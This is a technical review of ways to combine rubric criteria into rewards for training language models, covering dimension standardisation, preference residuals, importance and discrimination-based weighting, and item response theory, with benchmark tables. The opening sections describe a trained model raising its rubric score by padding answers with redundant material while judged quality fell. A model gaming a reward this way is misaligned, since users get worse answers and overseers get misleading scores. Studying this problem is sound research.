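*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* grouped rubric criteria into dimensions, first to study the effects of training on a weighted sum and then to change the reward. The paper trained Qwen3-4B on 6,400 RubricHub prompts in each of three subjects, chat, science and medicine, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Individual criteria were too numerous and specific to track, so it defined a few broad dimensions for each subject and used GPT-5.4 to assign every criterion to exactly one. The dimensions for chat were instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning helpfulness, communication style and safety. Each prompt's rubric covered two to five of them.

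During chat training, the total rubric score kept rising, but the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares its answers with a baseline model's, rose at first and then declined. The communication score stayed roughly level. Because scores on different dimensions tend to move together, the researchers used a form of whitening to remove the part of each score that the other dimensions could predict. The remaining parts of the communication style and factual reliability scores both fell clearly.

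They attributed the fall in communication to answers that met more criteria by listing irrelevant or redundant material. Scores on the conciseness criteria fell steadily. These criteria account for a third of the points for communication style, so scores on the other communication criteria must have improved. A loss of brevity can therefore go unnoticed even when communication is scored separately.

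### Standardising each dimension

The researchers' remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation, makes answers compete within each dimension before it combines them. The model writes eight answers to a prompt. If $S_{i,d}$ is the score of answer $i$ on dimension $d$, the training program calculates

$$A_{i,d}=\frac{S_{i,d}-\mu_d}{\sigma_d},\qquad R_i=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} A_{i,d},$$

where $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the average and standard deviation of the eight scores on that dimension. (A tiny constant added to $\sigma_d$ prevents division by zero.) After this step, every dimension on which the answers differ has the same average and spread, so a dimension with twelve criteria has no more influence than a dimension with one. The program then standardises $R_i$ within the group as well, which keeps the updates from different prompts on a common scale.

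The table shows average scores from steps 400 to 600, late in training. *Rubric Dropout*, which ignores random criteria at each step, serves as a comparison. ResearchQA and GPQA Diamond are science tests.

| Training reward | Arena-Hard (chat) | ResearchQA | GPQA Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.8 | 60.7 | 36.4 | 34.6 |
| Weighted sum | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
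| Sum, 30% of criteria dropped | 68.7 | 81.8 | 43.9 | 55.5 |
| Sum, 50% of criteria dropped | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Standardised dimensions | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

The Arena-Hard result is the most relevant because its judge does not use the training rubrics. Slower learning doesn't explain the gain, since the total rubric score rose at almost the same pace under both rewards. The model earned about as many points but spread them more evenly over the dimensions. These are averages over checkpoints, not repeated runs, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

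Scores on the conciseness criteria also held up better. At the last step, the average answer length was 4,496 with standardised dimensions and 5,180 with the sum (the paper gives no unit). Length still grew by about 37% between steps 400 and 600, almost the same rate as with the sum.

In medicine, standardising added 1.9 points to the sum's score, hardly more than dropping random criteria did. The researchers note that the medical rubrics already had the most balanced weights, which left less to correct. Yet *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the largest loss of quality in medicine. If both are right, uneven weights between broad dimensions are unlikely to be the main cause of that loss. HealthBench mostly tests content, so it could also have missed part of any improvement from standardising.

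### Why a plain average did worse

The researchers also tried the simpler formula from the start of this section, which averages the raw dimension scores. On Arena-Hard it peaked at 70.8, the same as the weighted sum, but it averaged 64.8 late in training, compared with 67.4 for the weighted sum. They explain that raw scores vary more on some dimensions than on others, and the dimensions that vary most have the most influence on the average.

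Dimensions with few criteria are the most likely to have widely spread scores. A dimension with one criterion can only score 0 or 1, while a dimension with ten usually scores somewhere in between. If all the criteria are equally hard and independent, the one-criterion score varies about 3.2 times as much as the ten-criterion score. In the weighted sum, the ten-criterion dimension varies about 3.2 times as much as the one-criterion dimension. In this made-up group of four answers, ten criteria cover facts and one covers communication.

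| Answer | Facts | Communication | Weighted sum | Plain average | Standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9/10 | 0/1 | 0.82 | 0.45 | +0.21 |
| 2 | 7/10 | 0/1 | 0.64 | 0.35 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 7/10 | 1/1 | 0.73 | 0.85 | +0.50 |
| 4 | 5/10 | 1/1 | 0.55 | 0.75 | −0.21 |

Under the plain average, the communication verdict outweighs the facts. Answer 4 has half the facts and still easily beats answer 1, which has nine tenths of them. If the judge got that verdict wrong, training would push hard in the wrong direction. Standardising puts answer 3 first, because it does reasonably well on both dimensions, and puts answer 1 ahead of answer 4.

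Standardising has drawbacks too. If the group for the fever prompt contained only A and B, each would score +1 on one dimension and −1 on the other, and they would tie, because two different scores always standardise to +1 and −1, however large the gap between them. In a group of eight, if only one answer fails a one-criterion dimension, it gets −2.65 there and the other seven get +0.38, so a single mistaken verdict can penalise an answer heavily.

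Standardised scores also only compare answers with each other. If all eight answers bury the urgent advice, that failure doesn't affect the comparison, and the best answer still earns a reward. Yu, Wang and colleagues, who train models on questions about images, warn that stretching scores within a group could give full credit for an essential criterion that every answer failed, so their rescaling keeps such a group below the pass mark.

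### Quality that no criterion names

Sharing the score equally cannot help a quality that the rubric leaves out. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* measures how much was missing by using a preference model, a reward model that gives each answer one overall score without reading any criteria. These are the late-training averages on Arena-Hard for chat.

| Training reward | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of criteria | 67.4 |
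| Standardised dimensions | 72.5 |
| Preference model alone | 77.1 |
| Preference score added to the weighted sum | 78.1 |
| Preference score as one more standardised dimension | 78.1 |
| Preference score after removing what the rubric explains | 79.6 |

The preference model alone beat the weighted sum by 9.7 points. Standardising the dimensions closed about half of that gap, which suggests that in chat, distortion from the summation and omissions in the criteria contributed about equally to it.

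The last row is the researchers' second method, Residual Semantic Dimension Completion. A preference score partly repeats the rubric, because people tend to prefer answers that are accurate and follow instructions. The method predicts the preference score from the rubric's dimensions and keeps only the part it could not predict. Suppose there is one rubric dimension, and its standardised score $r$ has a correlation of 0.6 with the standardised preference score $p$. The part left over, rescaled to the usual spread, is

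$$u=\frac{p-0.6\,r}{0.8}.$$

Suppose the preference model gives two answers the same score, $p=1$. An answer with a rubric score of $r=1$ has a leftover of 0.5, because the rubric score already explains much of its appeal. An answer with $r=-1$ has a leftover of 2.0. The leftover then counts as one more dimension with an equal share. On the fever prompt, it could reward A for leading with the urgent advice even if no criterion covered order.

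The leftover would also include any preference for length or formatting that the rubric doesn't explain. Gunjal and colleagues gave such preferences as one reason to choose rubrics over reward models. The benchmark may also favour the preference model, since both rest on overall judgments of answers. The researchers tested this method only in chat because there are few ready-made preference models for medicine and science.

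### Weights based on importance

A developer can try to weight each criterion by its importance instead of fixing shares for whole dimensions. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers to a question about the capital of France. One correctly names Paris, while the other names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, the wrong answer wins because it meets more criteria.

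Their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, shows a language model two criteria at a time and asks which matters more for the prompt. It asks about each pair in both orders, and counts one criterion as more important only if the two replies agree. That criterion should then have $\alpha$ times the other's weight. The weights come from the principal eigenvector of the table of comparisons, a standard way to find the weights that best fit all the ratios. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, as when the model ranks three criteria in a circle, the model repeats them with the earlier reasons in view.

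Suppose the Paris rubric has only those three criteria, the model ranks correctness above the other two, and $\alpha$ is 3. Correctness gets a weight of 0.6 and the others get 0.2 each, so the right answer wins 0.6 to 0.4. With three minor criteria instead of two, the answers tie, and with four the wrong one wins again. A fixed ratio raises the number of minor criteria needed to outweigh an essential one, but enough of them still can.

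Yang, Pan and colleagues tested several kinds of weights on pairs of answers where the preferred one was known. Every method used the same criteria and verdicts, so any difference in results comes from the weights. One kind, the whitened weights of Shen, Qiu and colleagues, is set without regard to importance and is lower for criteria that rise and fall together.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Assigned all at once by a model | Whitened weights | Pairwise importance |
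|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

Pairwise importance came first on all six. Whitened weights, which ignore importance, achieved nearly two thirds of its average gain, so a good part of the benefit may come from discounting overlap, which the pairwise comparisons can also do. The researchers chose $\alpha$ separately for each benchmark, but in a check on four benchmarks, every ratio of 2 or more that they tried beat whitening on average.

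The weights also helped in training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Qwen2.5-3B won 16.7% of comparisons before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights and 23.5% after training with pairwise importance. For Qwen3-4B the figures were 42.1%, 43.7% and 46.4%. These win rates are corrected for answer length, so longer answers are less likely to explain the gain.

These results are in tension with the control in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where new weights that favoured critical criteria did not improve medical judgment. Different ideas of what counts as important may partly explain this. Yang, Pan and colleagues treat formatting and tone as typically minor, and the Paris rubric has the opposite fault to the fever rubric. In the fever comparison, A would win at any ratio above 2.5 if the model ranked order and brevity above the content criteria. If the model ranked them low, as matters of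 presentation, the method would increase the tilt. Yang, Pan and colleagues caution that a model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in fields such as healthcare. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of criteria, so 30 criteria need 870 queries per round.

### Weights based on what separates the answers

A model learns nothing from a criterion, even an important one, if all the sampled answers meet it or all fail it. Tyagi and colleagues measured how often this happens on 1,300 prompts from HealthBench and their image collection. Between 45% and 51% of the weight within categories went to criteria on which all of an untrained model's answers got the same verdict. This was also true of about half of the criteria with the most points, so importance did not predict whether a criterion would distinguish between answers.

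Their method, POW3R, gives every category an equal share and moves weight only inside categories. If a fraction $p$ of the answers meet a criterion, its verdicts have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest when half the answers meet it and zero when all or none do. The method multiplies the criterion's points by a factor based on this standard deviation, within limits that keep any criterion from losing all its weight. POW3R did better in 24 of 30 comparisons with other rewards, including equal category shares without reweighting, and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. The comparisons used average rubric scores and the share of answers meeting every required criterion, so the results are evidence of faster learning of the rubric but not of better judgment.

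Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, shift weight toward criteria with room for improvement. They estimate how nearly the model has mastered criterion $k$ by averaging its scores over the sampled answers, with more weight on the better answers. If this average is $P_k$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the new weight is proportional to

$$w_k\,(1-P_k)^2 .$$

A criterion scored at 0.4 gets 36 times the weight of an equally important criterion scored at 0.9. Across three models and six benchmarks, the better of two versions of this weighting method beat the best fixed rule every time, with average gains of 1.4 to 2.5 points. Two stricter rules, a veto and a reward that concentrates on the lowest criterion score, did worse on average than ordinary fixed weights for all three models.

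Whether this corrects the tilt depends on which criteria the model fails more often. If it usually meets the eight content criteria in the fever rubric ($P=0.9$) and often fails the two quality criteria ($P=0.4$), quality's share rises from 20% to 90%. If the figures are reversed, quality's share falls below 1%. Untrained models tend to start in the second case, with short answers that leave things out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical training run, the model at first met 28% of presence criteria and 52% of absence criteria, weighted by points. With those rates as rough values of $P$, the formula would cut the absence criteria's share from about 9% to 4%, and that share would still be only 7% at the end of training.

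*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts criteria into capabilities that recur across questions, gives each capability an equal share of the score, and then adds credit for answers that do well on the capability where the model is weakest. On scientific questions, models trained this way scored up to 7.6 points higher than models whose training ignored this structure. But the method also prompts the model with hints about the weak capability, so the gain isn't due to the weighting alone.

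### Item response theory and a single shared quality

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* goes furthest in replacing importance with evidence. It treats criteria like questions in an exam. Each has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. A small network predicts both from the criterion's text and updates its predictions during training. An answer of quality $z$ meets the criterion with probability

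$$\Phi\bigl(a_j(z-b_j)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all of an answer's verdicts, with a mild pull toward the average. Two answers that meet the same number of criteria can therefore earn different rewards, depending on which criteria they met.

On four sets of medical, science and general prompts, Qwen3.5-4B trained this way earned 75.5% of the available rubric points, compared with 73.8% for the weighted sum and 74.7% for POW3R. With two other models, the share of criteria met was within 0.2 points of the share met with the weighted sum. The median answer was shorter in all 12 combinations of model and prompt set, by 11% to 48% on average depending on the model. The method can also choose which criteria to judge. When it skipped half of each rubric, it nearly matched a weighted sum that used every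 criterion, which means that much of a long list adds little information for training.

All of this assumes that answers with more of one shared quality are more likely to meet every criterion. In the fever rubric, answers that meet more content criteria tend to be longer, so they are less likely to be short enough to act on. Eight of the ten criteria are about content, so the shared quality would mostly reflect coverage. Discrimination can't be negative in the model, so the value for brevity would probably be close to zero, and brevity would hardly count. The researchers limit their claims to rubrics that measure one thing, and suggest using several qualities for rubrics with explicit trade-offs. Someone would then again have to decide what share of the score each quality gets.

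### Equal points with unequal influence

Even criteria with equal points can differ in influence, because judges separate good answers from bad more sharply on some criteria than on others. Fan, Wu and colleagues call this reward gain imbalance. A criterion's gain is the difference between the judge's average score for answers that meet it and for answers that don't, and its influence on the expected total is its points times its gain. Suppose a judge scores each criterion by how likely it thinks the answer is to meet it. For stating the 38 °C threshold, it gives 0.98 to answers that do and 0.02 to answers that don't. For putting urgent care first, it gives 0.65 and 0.40. The gains are 0.96 and 0.25, so at equal points, stating the threshold counts almost four times as much as putting urgent care first. Vague quality criteria could lose influence in this way even if their points stay the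 same.

Fan, Wu and colleagues corrected the imbalance by using the true verdicts to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain. A 7-billion-parameter judge then ranked fewer groups of answers correctly in five of six tests. In one of those five, the share ranked correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion. Standardising whole dimensions carries a similar risk, but the risk is smaller when a dimension averages several verdicts.

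Their remedy, which limits how far any one criterion can separate two answers, did better. A small model trained with it scored 52.2 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 for the judge's raw scores and 43.3 before training. They report that a benchmark's official importance weights lowered ranking accuracy in four of ten tests and raised it in four. That is weak evidence against importance weights, because the correct ranking in these tests was based only on the number of criteria each answer met.

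### Who draws the dimensions

Giving each quality an equal share of the score is a value judgement, and physicians may not agree with it. HealthBench labels 39% of its criteria as completeness and 4% as instruction following. Giving each of its five labels a fifth of the score would roughly halve the influence of completeness and multiply that of instruction following by about five.

The result also depends on how the dimensions are chosen. Splitting a dimension gives its subject more of the score, just as splitting a criterion does in a sum. The table shows the two fever answers' scores under four sets of equally weighted dimensions, using the same ten verdicts throughout.

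| Dimensions | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Content; quality | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Content; order; brevity | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Essential facts; extra facts; quality | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Essential facts; care at home; background; quality | 0.50 | 0.75 |

In the last row, "care at home" covers taking a temperature, warning signs and feeds, and "background" covers causes and hospital tests. Each division is reasonable, but the result can be a win for A, a tie or a win for B, depending on which division is used.

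*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* acknowledges that its dimensions were drawn by hand and that other people might draw them differently. The choice of dimensions also limits how much equal shares can help brevity. Conciseness criteria hold a third of the points for communication style, which gets a fifth of the score when a rubric covers all five dimensions, so they control about 7% of the score. The shares also vary across prompts, because a rubric that covers only two dimensions gives each of them half.

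A plain sum also reflects a judgement about how much each quality matters, but nobody makes that judgement deliberately. With fixed shares, someone has to name the qualities and state what each is worth, and a paediatrician can then object that clear emergency advice deserves more than a fifth. The shares can be unequal, but they have to be settled before anyone writes the criteria. Otherwise, a long list under one heading will look like a reason to split that heading in two.
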